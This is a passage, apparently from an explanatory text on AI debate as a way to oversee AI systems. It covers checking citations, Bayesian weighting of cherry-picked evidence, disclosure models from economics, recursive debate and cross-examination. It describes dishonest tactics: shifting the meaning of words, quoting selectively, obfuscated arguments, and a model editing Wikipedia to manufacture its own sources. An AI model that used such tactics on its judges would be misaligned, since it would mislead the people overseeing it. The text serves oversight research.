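The debater who argued for the time machine factory had verified quotes because those words appear in the story. In one of them, the companion exclaims that this must be the assembly area. The program can confirm that he says this, but it can't check whether he is right. The debater for the prison anticipated this problem and argued that Dan had only been pretending that such a factory existed.

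A debater can also place an accurate quotation in the wrong scene. In another debate that Radhakrishnan published, a debater quoted the same line about a character laughing as a reaction to two different events, and the program verified it both times. That debater was defending the right answer, so misuse of a source doesn't show which side is wrong.

Debaters can also stop quoting too early. Suppose the fertiliser report had said: "Treated plots yielded 12% more than untreated plots, a difference that irrigation may explain." Debater A could quote only the words before the comma, and the quote would still pass verification. The simplest protection is to automatically show the judge the whole paragraph around each quotation.

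The paragraph around a quotation isn't always enough. In the original dispute, the irrigation figures were in a table elsewhere in the report, and nothing near A's quotation mentioned them. To find them, the judge would have needed to read the entire report or have an opponent who had read it and would point them out in order to win.

### Does the passage support the claim?

A passage **supports** a claim when, read in context, it gives good reason to accept the claim. Support can be full, partial or absent. It is often partial because the debater has dropped a qualification, turned "some" into "all", or presented a correlation as a cause.

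Current research agents fail most often by citing pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. The researchers then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts for only 39% to 77% of citations, depending on the model.

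When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. A debater who cites forty pages after a long search may therefore deserve more suspicion than one who cites three.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found a lower but still serious failure rate. They collected ten models' answers to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and scored 761,495 citations on a five-level scale. The answer misrepresented its source in 30.6% of citations, and the rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% between models. Most citations scored at one end of the scale or the other, meaning the source either fully supported the sentence or did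 not contain what it said.

The two sets of figures differ partly because of how the researchers counted. Onweller and colleagues counted a citation as a failure if the checker was uncertain. They also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage applied to all the uncited sentences before it, so they may have checked some sources against claims that the model did not cite them for. Neither study covers the newest models, so the exact rates may already be out of date. Both still suggest that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

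### How far to trust an automatic checker

In both studies, a language model decided whether each passage supported its claim. Using a model this way would save a debate judge a lot of reading, so the accuracy of such checkers matters.

Seo and colleagues compared their checker with the majority view of three people on samples of 200 items. Cohen's kappa was between 0.79 and 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three model checkers agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims. The two annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled, so some of the disagreement may reflect borderline cases on which people also differ.

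Checkers also make different kinds of mistakes. In that audit, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that a person had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be too lenient. A strict checker penalises honest debaters for loose wording, but a lenient one is worse for a debate because it may accept the overstated citations that a debater with a weak case would try to use.

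Older and smaller models are much less dependable. Onweller and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro-F1 of only 0.80. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that model judges could give the same item different ratings on repeated runs. One judge, Llama 3.1, was right about 59% of the time on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and taking a majority vote over three runs raised this to only 61%. Newer and larger models generally did better, but results varied greatly between datasets.

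Suppose a debater provides 100 citations, of which 70 support their claims, and the checker correctly classifies 90% of both the good and the bad ones. It flags 27 of the 30 bad citations and 7 of the 70 good ones. A person then has 34 citations to read instead of 100, and about one in five of those is fine. The checker is useful as a first pass, but it misses three bad citations, so it isn't safe enough for a citation that could decide the debate.

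### Citation precision and citation recall

**Citation precision** and **citation recall** measure how well a debater's citations support the debater's claims. Precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are cited for, and recall is the share of claims that the citations support.

Suppose Debater B returns to the fertiliser dispute with sources, including one for the missing irrigation figure. B makes five factual claims and gives six citations.

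| B's claim | Source | What the judge finds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the treated plots received irrigation | Table in the trial report | Full support |
| Irrigation alone raises yields by about 10% | An irrigation trial | Partial support: it reports gains of "up to 10%" |
| The same claim | A farming handbook | No support: it recommends irrigation but gives no figure |
| The season was unusually dry | Weather records | Full support |
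| The same claim | Notes in the trial report | Full support |
| The untreated plots had poorer soil | A soil survey | No support: the survey doesn't exist |
| The fertiliser's manufacturer paid for the trial | None | Nothing to check |

Three of the six citations give full support, so precision is 50%. Two of the five claims have full support, so recall is 40%. If partial support counts, precision rises to 67% (four of six) and recall to 60% (three of five). A judge should therefore decide how to treat partial support before comparing two debaters.

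B infers from the other claims that the fertiliser did almost nothing. This conclusion is not in the table, and a judge could not expect any source to state it.

A debater can improve precision without improving the case. If B drops the three citations that don't fully support its claims, precision on the strict count rises to 100% while recall stays at 40%. If B instead adds three more weather records, precision rises from 50% to 67%, and recall still doesn't change. The failure rates that Onweller and Seo report are closer to precision than to recall, because they leave out claims for which the model cited nothing.

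Neither number reflects how much a claim matters. The irrigation figure counts as one claim out of five, yet the dispute depends on it. A gain of "up to 10%" could be 3%, and the fertiliser would then account for 9 of the 12 points.

### Is the source itself sound?

A source can pass all the earlier checks and still be a poor basis for the claim. Seo and colleagues rated whether each type of source suited the subject. For example, a personal blog might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Unsuitable types of source made up 27.1% of citations, and for most models the rate was nearly twice as high on high-stakes subjects as on others. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages and forums were especially likely to block them.

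Models that chose better sources did not necessarily represent them accurately. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources in only 8% of its citations but misrepresented its sources in 42%. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30% and 12%. A judge still needs to read the cited source after confirming that it comes from a respectable institution.

A source's type is only a rough guide, because a good journal can publish a paper and later retract it. A retracted paper still passes the quotation and support checks because its words haven't changed. Before reading a paper closely, the judge should search for its title together with "retraction", which takes a minute. This search won't catch a paper that other researchers have discredited but nobody has retracted.

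Many sources repeat what another source found. A news story about a trial may round a figure or leave out a condition, so the judge should follow the claim back to the trial itself. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* notes that errors in references are common even in peer-reviewed papers, so tracing a claim can go wrong there too.

The judge should treat pages written by a language model the same way. The judge can't tell from fluent prose where the facts came from, and a page that names no original source adds little to the debater's own word.

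Support is circular when a claim's sources trace back to the claim itself. Two websites may each cite the other for the same figure, or a model may cite a page that took the figure from one of the model's own earlier answers. Nakano and colleagues warned that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for itself, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. They prevented such edits by limiting WebGPT to searching and following existing links. Debaters with wider access to the web need another safeguard, such as a rule that the judge accepts only pages with an archived copy from before the debate began.

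## Deciding how much a checked source should count

A quotation can be genuine and support the claim it is cited for, yet still prove very little, because someone with a stake in the debate chose it. Suppose researchers have run twenty trials of the fertiliser, and Debater A quotes three sound ones that found higher yields. The more easily A could have found three such trials if the fertiliser did nothing, the less weight the judge should give them.

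### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A judge who thinks there is a 20% chance that the fertiliser works has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. After seeing some evidence, the judge should multiply:

new odds = old odds × (probability of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of this evidence if it is false)

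The fraction in brackets is the **likelihood ratio**, which measures how much the evidence should count. Suppose each trial has a 0.7 chance of favouring the fertiliser if the fertiliser works and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. One favourable trial multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The judge's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.58, a probability of 37%. An unfavourable trial multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

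Evidence that would exist whether the claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the judge's view. The manufacturer would print a brochure praising the fertiliser even if it didn't work, so the brochure should count for almost nothing, however accurately A quotes it.

If the judge draws three of the twenty trials at random and all three are favourable, the ratio is 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33, or about 12.7. But A read all twenty and picked three favourable ones, so the judge learns only that at least three exist. If the fertiliser works, finding at least three is practically certain. If it doesn't, about six of the twenty trials will still favour it by chance, and the probability of finding at least three is 96.5%, so the ratio is 1/0.965, or about 1.04.

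Now suppose Debater B cites the trials that A left out, and the complete record is 13 for and 7 against. Seven of the favourable trials cancel the seven unfavourable ones, and the remaining six each multiply the odds by 2.33, for a combined factor of about 161.

| What the judge sees | Odds multiplied by | A judge who started at 20% ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Three favourable trials, drawn at random | 12.7 | 76% |
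| Three favourable trials, picked by A from all twenty | 1.04 | 21% |
| All twenty trials, 13 for and 7 against | 161 | 98% |

The same three quotations appear in every row. B's citations all count against the fertiliser, but the judge ends up far more confident in it because the citations show how few unfavourable trials there were to find.

The discount for selection depends on how many trials A had to choose from. Three favourable trials give the full ratio of 12.7 if A had only three to choose from, about 5.1 if A had five, and about 1.6 if A had ten. If A had twenty, they are worth almost nothing as evidence. A research agent that reads a hundred pages before citing three has had plenty of choice. Asking for more favourable trials also helps. If A can produce eight out of the twenty, the ratio is about 4.4, and if A can produce ten, it is about 20, because a useless fertiliser would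 rarely have that many in its favour.

A debater arguing for the true answer will also pick its best evidence, so the discount doesn't imply that A is dishonest, and the judge should apply it to both sides. The calculation also treats the twenty trials as all that anyone ran. If researchers tend not to publish disappointing results, the available trials are already a selected set before the debate starts.

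In practice, the judge has to estimate figures like 0.7 and 0.3. But 12.7 and 1.04 are so far apart that even crude estimates will usually be enough to tell whether selection matters.

### When several sources repeat one original

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the trials are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. This means that if the judge already knew whether the fertiliser worked, one trial's result would not help predict another's. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, consider independence an especially good approximation for questionnaire answers from unconnected people, and often a reasonable one for everyday choices such as which car to buy.

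Multiplying the ratios greatly overstates the evidence when sources copy each other. Suppose A cites a trial, a review article that describes the trial, and a news story based on the review. Once the trial has come out favourable, the review and the news story will report that result whether or not the fertiliser works, so each of them has a ratio of 1. The three citations together have a ratio of 2.33, instead of the 12.7 they would have if they were independent.

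Often the judge can't tell whether a source is a copy. Suppose the second source is equally likely to repeat the first or to report a new trial. The probability that it is favourable is then 0.85 if the fertiliser works (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) and 0.65 if it doesn't (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3). A favourable second source therefore multiplies the odds that the fertiliser works by 1.31, compared with 2.33 if the judge knew it reported a new trial.

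Counting duplicate reports separately can make evenly split evidence look like a large majority. If seven of the thirteen favourable reports describe the same trial, the record contains seven favourable trials and seven unfavourable ones. The factor of 161 then falls to 1, which leaves the judge's initial view unchanged.

Separate trials can also share a flaw. If every team irrigated only the treated plots, each trial would probably find higher yields whether or not the fertiliser worked. Ten such trials may be hardly better evidence than one, even though no team copied another.

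### Evidence that a debater can withhold but not forge

Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, usually with a seller and a buyer in place of a debater and a judge. They distinguish evidence that an interested party can hide but cannot fake from **cheap talk**, statements that the party can make freely and nobody can verify.

Crawford and Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk in 1982, with one informed sender and one receiver who has to act. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, gives two cases in which such talk conveys nothing in equilibrium, where each party's behaviour is the best response to the other's. The first is when the sender and receiver have exactly opposed interests, and the second is when the sender wants the same action whatever the facts are. Some information can get through if their interests partly coincide.

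A debater with an assigned side argues for the same verdict whatever the facts are. If an unsupported claim like "most trials support me" could sway the judge, the debater would make it whether or not it was true, so the judge should give it no weight.

Evidence that A cannot forge is different, and under ideal conditions a single interested party will reveal all of it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has data about a product and earns more when the buyer purchases more. He can hide any of the data or describe it vaguely, but he can't misreport it. Milgrom showed that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

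The salesman can always show all his data, so he will never settle for a report that leaves the buyer with too low an estimate of the product. A rational buyer who understands the salesman's strategy also can't overestimate the product on average. Since no estimate is too low and the average isn't too high, no estimate can be too high either. The buyer assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be, so the salesman gains nothing by hiding data.

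A judge with a complete register of fertiliser trials could use the same reasoning. If the register lists twenty trials and A shows thirteen favourable ones, the judge can presume, without hearing from B, that the other seven are unfavourable.

But the result depends on strong conditions. Disclosure has to cost nothing, and the buyer has to be able to detect that something is missing. Milgrom notes that this amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A judge who doesn't know how many trials exist can't verify this. Silence is also ambiguous when a debater might have failed to find a study. In a 1994 model by the economist Hyun Song Shin, each of two opposed parties receives a given piece of evidence only with some probability, and there is an equilibrium in which both report only the evidence that favors them.

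Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only k of N observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable. For this version, Milgrom assumed that the observations are independent given the product's quality, and that a higher reading is always better news.

A's three quotations are an example of this, with k = 3 and N = 20. Milgrom's buyer concludes only that the hidden observations are no better than the worst one shown. A judge who reasons this way learns almost nothing if each trial's result is simply "for" or "against", but learns more if the results are amounts. For example, if A's three best trials showed gains of 12%, 11% and 4%, the judge can infer that none of the other seventeen showed more than 4%.

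### What an opponent adds

Since a suspicious and well-informed judge can sometimes manage with one party, it isn't obvious what a second one contributes. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Their answer depends on the decision-maker and on how far the parties' interests conflict:

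- If the decision-maker reasons strategically and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want, competition may be unnecessary.
- If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough.
- If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill.

The last of these is the best argument economics offers for debate. It rests on Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition that, whatever the facts are, at least one party wants them known. In a two-sided debate, that party is the side the complete evidence favours. When the record is 13 to 7, A wants the judge to see all of it, and if it were 7 to 13, B would.

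An opponent especially helps a naive judge, who forgets that A chose which trials to quote. If this judge sees only A's three quotations, they will multiply the odds by 12.7. If B replies with three unfavourable trials, the judge will leave the odds unchanged. That is also the right answer for a judge who allows for selection, since both debaters could almost certainly find three trials supporting their side whether or not the fertiliser worked.

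But neither judge has come close to 161. Even if A wants the facts known, it can't present them if the format leaves no room. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) found that when disclosing verifiable evidence is costly, a party may reveal less if others reveal more, and the receiver can end up worse off with additional parties. Searching and reading take computation for AI debaters, so adding a third won't necessarily bring out more evidence.

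### Why the force of a reply depends on what it answers

A judge with room for only a few citations can learn more from them by deciding in advance which ones to expect. Fishman and Hagerty showed this in 1990 for a speaker who has several equally informative signals and may present only one. The listener's best rule is to rank the signals beforehand and infer from the speaker's choice that every signal ranked higher was unfavourable.

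The judge might list the twenty trials from largest to smallest before the debate. Knowing the rule, A will cite the largest trial that favours the fertiliser. If that is the largest of all twenty, the odds are multiplied by the full 2.33. If it is the third largest, A has in effect conceded that the two larger trials were not favourable, and the odds fall to 0.43 of what they were. One citation under this rule can be worth more than three that A picks freely. If A cites the three largest trials and all are favourable, the ratio is again 12.7, because the results did not affect which trials came first.

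Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, extended the idea to two debaters. Their listener has to choose between two outcomes based on five independent and equally important facts. Each fact favours one debater, and the listener wants to side with whoever has at least three. The debaters know all five facts, but they can't lie and can present only facts in their own favour. The listener has time to hear just two facts in total.

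The five facts can turn out in 32 ways. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that give the wrong verdict in the fewest of these cases, counting a verdict that is wrong half the time as half a mistake.

| Format | Fewest possible mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two facts and the other says nothing | 4 |
| Each debater presents one fact at the same time | 5 |
| One debater presents a fact and the other replies with one | 3 |

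The obvious rule for a lone speaker is to let them win if they present any two of the five facts. This rule makes ten mistakes, one for each way of holding exactly two facts. A better rule splits the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requires the speaker to present two facts from the same group. A speaker who holds three facts can always meet this requirement, but one who holds only two often can't.

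Under the best rule, the reply B needs depends on which fact A presents, even though all five facts are equally informative. If A presents fact 1, B can win only by answering with fact 2. If A presents fact 3, B can win only with fact 4. Neither fact 1 nor fact 3 is therefore a winning reply to the other.

The reason is that a reply also shows which replies B didn't have. Suppose A presents fact 1 and B answers with fact 3. B would have used fact 2 if it could, so the judge can infer that fact 2 also favours A. A now has two facts to B's one and needs only one of the two still unknown, so the probability that A is right is 75%.

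People seem to react in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, against an opponent who had just cited a decline in Bangkok. They could cite an improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another group chose Brussels. An answer from far away suggests that the nearby cities also declined, even though nearness has no bearing on the question.

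These were small, informal surveys, and Glazer and Rubinstein say they are not offering a general theory of debate. Their result also depends on debaters who know all the facts and understand the rule. A judge can still use a weaker version. If A cites a large wheat trial on dry soil and B answers with a greenhouse experiment on tomatoes, the judge should ask B what other large wheat trials on dry soil found. If B has read them and can't cite one against A, that counts in A's favour.

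### A model of debates about true facts

The economic models mostly concern how a shrewd listener should interpret what interested parties choose to reveal. Kovařík and Carey studied a more trusting judge in **feature debate**, their model of AI debate based on the digit game described earlier. In this model, the world is a long list of features, and the question has an answer between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true, that depends on some of those features.

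Both debaters know every feature. Each proposes an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge works out the expected answer from the revealed features, and the debater whose proposal is closer to it wins. The judge can test only one feature per debate, but as in the game with the cat and dog photographs, the threat of that test keeps the debaters honest about individual features.

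The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely different worlds are and updates correctly on each feature, except that the judge treats the features as if nobody had selected them. This is the judge who multiplies by 12.7 in the earlier example.

The true answer wins if it depends on no more than N features. Either debater alone can then reveal all the relevant features, so the judge's estimate will be exactly right whatever the opponent does. Since both debaters know this, both do best by proposing the true answer at the start.

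Kovařík and Carey prove that N + 1 relevant features are enough for the judge's error to be as large as possible in the worst case. They describe three kinds of question on which debate goes wrong even though every revealed fact is true.

**One side needs more facts than the other.** Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, and the judge gives each an independent 50% chance. All ten hold, but each debater has only five turns. The honest debater reveals five of the conditions, while the opponent makes true but irrelevant statements. Five conditions are still unknown to the judge, who therefore gives the true claim a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%.

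Sometimes each new fact reverses the answer. For example, successive rulings may overturn and reinstate a court order, so whether it stands today depends on whether the number of reversals is even or odd. A judge who thinks each possible reversal is as likely to have happened as not stays at 50% until the last one is disclosed. A judge who thinks reversals are rare does worse, becoming confident after each disclosure that no more are coming and then changing sides at the next one, so the debater who speaks last wins.

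**A misleading fact takes time to explain.** B reveals that the laboratory that weighed the harvest had a faulty scale, and A then reveals that a second laboratory weighed it again and got the same result. The judge is back where they started, but A has used a turn. B can repeat this if there are enough such problems, and A, the honest side, fares worse when a single problem takes several facts to explain. The judge may run out of patience before A gets to the main evidence.

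### Strong facts, weak facts and short debates

Independent evidence is easier to handle. Kovařík and Carey work with the logarithm of the odds, so that likelihood ratios add up instead of multiplying. Each debater's best strategy is to reveal the strongest facts on its own side, and the order of speaking makes no difference. On this scale, the judge's error is the difference in strength between the evidence each debater has yet to reveal, so the judge is right if the remaining evidence is equally strong on both sides.

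With the 13-to-7 record, for example, if each side has three turns, A and B each show three trials and the odds don't change. A still has ten trials in reserve and B has four, so the judge hasn't seen A's six-trial lead. With ten turns, B runs out of trials after seven and has to fill the rest with irrelevant material, so the judge reaches a factor of 12.7 in A's favor. Reaching the full factor of 161 takes thirteen turns, though a judge who knew there were twenty trials could reach it sooner by noticing that B had run out after seven.

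A short debate left that judge undecided, but it can also lead a judge to the wrong conclusion. Suppose one excellent trial multiplies the odds in the fertiliser's favour by 9, and ten mediocre trials each cut them by a factor of 1.5. Together the ten cut the odds by a factor of about 58, so a judge who began undecided and saw all the evidence should end up at about 13%. But if each debater may cite only one source, the judge sees a 9 against a 1.5 and ends up at 86%. The judge continues to favour the fertiliser until the limit reaches six sources each. A strict limit on citations therefore favours a debater with one strong study over a debater with many modest ones.

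The model also gives a way to decide when a debate can end early. If debaters present their strongest evidence first, each citation can change the odds by no more than the one before it. Suppose the losing side's latest citation changed the odds by a factor of 1.5 and that side has two turns left. Those turns can change the odds by at most a factor of 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5). If that isn't enough to catch up, the judge can stop without affecting the verdict.

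The other test is to run the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If ideal debaters would bring the judge to 30% in one order and 70% in the other, the debate can produce an answer that is at least 20 points off. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one gives only limited reassurance, because the verdict for the one excellent trial was the same in both orders and was wrong.

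### Claims that one fact can refute

The debaters in that model can only reveal facts one at a time, so they can't say "thirteen of the twenty trials support me" and leave the opponent to find the error. Kovařík and Carey think that allowing such high-level claims would often shorten debates and reward consistency, and they regard it as critical to the success of debate.

Earlier theory supports them. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied speakers who take turns and can prove only a little of what they say. They found that the listener can still reach the right conclusion while knowing hardly anything about the speakers except that their preferences conflict. When the listener is about to draw a false conclusion, one of the speakers has a reason to correct it. In Glazer and Rubinstein's summary of the result, the listener can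 believe one party unless the other refutes it.

Glazer and Rubinstein describe a version of their own game that works this way and never reaches a wrong verdict. A names three of the five facts as favourable, without proving any of them. B wins only by showing that one of the three actually favours B. If at least three facts favour A, A can name three that B cannot refute. If fewer than three do, any list of three must include one that favours B. The listener therefore sides with the majority of the facts after checking at most one of them.

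The same method could shorten the debate about the fertiliser. A names the thirteen trials it counts as favourable, and B picks one for the judge to open. If that trial is unfavourable, or is a second report of a trial already on the list, A's count is wrong. One reading by the judge could then replace twenty citations, provided that B has read all the trials and is trying to win.

What counts as an unfavourable trial also has to be clear. If B picks the trial in which only the treated plots had water, the judge can't tell from the report alone whether it belongs on A's list, and will have to decide whether B's reasoning about irrigation is sound.

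## Judging reasoning that the debater builds itself

Debater B claims that water explains most of the 12% difference between the treated and untreated plots. No source states this conclusion, so the judge has to assess the reasoning behind it. Splitting the argument into steps helps, because different steps need different kinds of checking.

| Step in B's argument | What it rests on | How the judge can test it |
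|---|---|---|
| Only the treated plots had irrigation | A table in the trial report | Open the report |
| Irrigation alone raises yields by about 10% | B's word | Ask B for a source |
| It would have done so on this farm, in this season | B's judgement | Ask what could make this farm different |
| Water alone would have given 110 and the treated plots gave 112, so the fertiliser added 2 | Arithmetic | Redo the subtraction |
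| The fertiliser therefore did not raise yields | An unstated premise that 2 is too small to count | Ask B to defend the premise |

Anyone can see a gap in the last step of the table without knowing about farming. B has to show that the fertiliser did not raise yields, but B's own figures still leave 2 points of the increase to the fertiliser. B could reply that plots often differ by that much anyway, but that is a new factual claim that needs its own support. So the judge should check whether the conclusion follows from the steps, as well as whether each step is true.

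Arithmetic, computer code and formal proofs are the easiest reasoning to judge, because the judge can check the work without trusting the debater. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can confirm a proof far too long for the judge to follow. The judge still has to read the theorem being proved. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a formal theorem may not match the informal claim it is supposed to express.

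Code can also hide a judgement inside a calculation. Suppose B submits 200 lines of statistical code that put the fertiliser's effect at 1.8%, and the judge runs the code and gets the same figure. If B chose to leave out six plots as "unrepresentative", every rerun will leave them out too. The judge can confirm the calculation by rerunning the code, but still has to assess B's reason for dropping the plots.

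### Breaking a long argument down

B's argument has five steps, but the reasoning behind an AI agent's research project might have thousands. In the method Irving and colleagues proposed for such arguments, the opponent disputes one claim, and the debater divides it into smaller claims that together imply it. The opponent then disputes one of those, and this continues until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. Later work calls this **recursive debate**.

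Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge has no time to test a million numbers. Bob disputes the total, so Alice has to give a separate count for each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob names a wrong one, and Alice splits that half in two.

After about 20 rounds, only one number is left, and Alice and Bob disagree about whether it is prime. The judge tests that number and learns who is right. The debate required about 20 additions and one test for primality. If Alice had given the true total, she could have given the true count at every split, and Bob would have had no error to pursue.

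The same method works on a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a 1,000-step simulation. She gives the simulation's state after 500 steps, and Bob says whether the error comes before or after that point. After about ten rounds of halving, they disagree over a single step. As Irving and colleagues describe it, this works only when the simulation involves no randomness.

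Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. If every claim in an argument rests on three others, and the argument is ten levels deep, there are 59,049 claims at the bottom, and the judge checks only one of them. The judge can still learn something about the rest from that claim, because an opponent who wanted to win chose which claim to challenge at each level. If the final claim is sound, either the argument has no flaw or the opponent failed to find it.

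### What the PSPACE result shows

Irving and colleagues made this idea precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with H, an algorithm that reads a text and answers yes or no. H has to run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text.

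The questions that H can answer alone form the class P. If a debater may suggest an answer for H to check, H can deal with the class NP. A completed sudoku grid is easy to check, for example, even if filling it in was hard. If an opponent may then reply, the first debater wins a question *q* when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

The formula means that there is a statement *x* that H accepts no matter what reply *y* the opponent makes. Each further turn adds a quantifier and, as far as anyone knows, lets the judge settle harder questions.

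If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, again no faster than a fixed power, debate can settle every question in **PSPACE**, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a limited amount of memory, however long it took. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A judge who could not work through all the possible games could still get the right answer from a game between two perfect players.

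The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning reply. In the prime-counting example, Bob needs the true count for every range that Alice mentions. That is easy below one million, but for numbers with a hundred digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10^50 steps. The theorem also assumes that the judge, H, never makes a mistake, which is not true of any person or language model. Irving and colleagues describe the whole comparison with complexity theory as an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve all of PSPACE.

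### Why forty good steps can make a doubtful argument

A long argument may well be unsound even if every step looks right to the judge. Suppose an argument has forty steps, all of which must hold, and each is 98% likely to be correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.98^40, or about 45%. At 95% per step, it is only 13%. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the judge would need to be about 99.7% sure of each step.

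The argument has a 45% chance of being sound only if the errors are independent, and they may not be. If the forty steps are either all correct or all wrong, for example because they depend on a single measurement, the chance is 98%. If no two errors ever occur together, it is 20%, because forty separate 2% risks add up to 80%. A flawed argument can also reach a true conclusion, so the conclusion may be more likely to be true than the argument is to be sound.

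Giving the steps to different people doesn't solve the problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The researchers could flag some invalid arguments this way, but judges' opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

In a recursive debate, the judge needs to be right about only one step. But the opponent has to find the wrong step, and the debater has to stick to one version of it.

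### Cross-examination

People found it hard to make their opponents do that. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and Irving ran debates between people about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters had assigned sides, and the team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

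Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand awkward questions or answered them with questions of their own. Some divided up the problem in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework.

The team switched to recursive debates, in which each round dealt with one disputed claim. This made it harder to change the subject, but dishonest debaters could still change what their words meant. For example, a debater might claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater says that three lie "between 0 and 5" and two lie "between 5 and 10". When challenged, the debater can list 2, 3 and 5 for the lower range, or 5 and 7 for the upper one. Each claim is true on some reading of "between",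 but no single reading makes both true without counting 5 twice.

The judge can spot this in an example about small numbers. It was much harder to spot when the disputed phrase was "the displacement due to the iceberg", which could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air inside it. A debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument came under attack.

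The team's remedy was **cross-examination**, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. This copy doesn't know which claim is now in dispute, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. With a language model, this means running the model again on the earlier part of the transcript. With people, the team used pairs of debaters who could not talk to each other, and the second member answered using the notes the first had taken by that earlier point.

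If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and at most 10, the upper range contains only one prime, so the second claim is false. If it says that both ranges include 5, the opponent can point out that the total counts 5 twice.

Debater A could use the same trick in the fertiliser dispute by claiming that the treated and untreated plots were "comparable". B can ask a copy of A, from before anyone mentioned water, whether comparable plots must have had the same irrigation. If the copy answers yes, the report's table refutes the claim. If it answers no, the claim doesn't support the conclusion that the fertiliser caused the difference.

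In theory, cross-examination expands the class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class made up, roughly, of questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. No judge could read such a proof, but the opponent can ask separate copies of the debater about parts of it and show the judge where their answers conflict. This works only if the copies can't coordinate.

Honest debaters can also contradict themselves if the question is obscure enough. A judge should therefore ignore an inconsistency unless it affects the claim in dispute. Otherwise, a debater with a weak case could win by asking obscure questions until two copies of an honest opponent gave different answers.

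### Obfuscated arguments

Even when every term has a fixed meaning, a debater may make an **obfuscated argument**, which is a long argument containing an error that the opponent cannot find with reasonable effort. The debater may not know where the error is either.

For example, suppose somebody multiplies two secret primes of about 300 digits each, as in cryptography, to make a 600-digit number N. Fast tests can show that N is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and no known method can find those on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime because no whole number from 2 up to the square root of N divides it. She splits this range into a lower and an upper half.

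Bob knows from a fast test that the claim is false, so one of the two halves must contain a divisor, but he doesn't know which. If he picks the wrong half, everything Alice says from then on is true. It would take around 1,000 halvings to reach a single number, and the chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10^300. Alice can argue this way without knowing where the divisor is.

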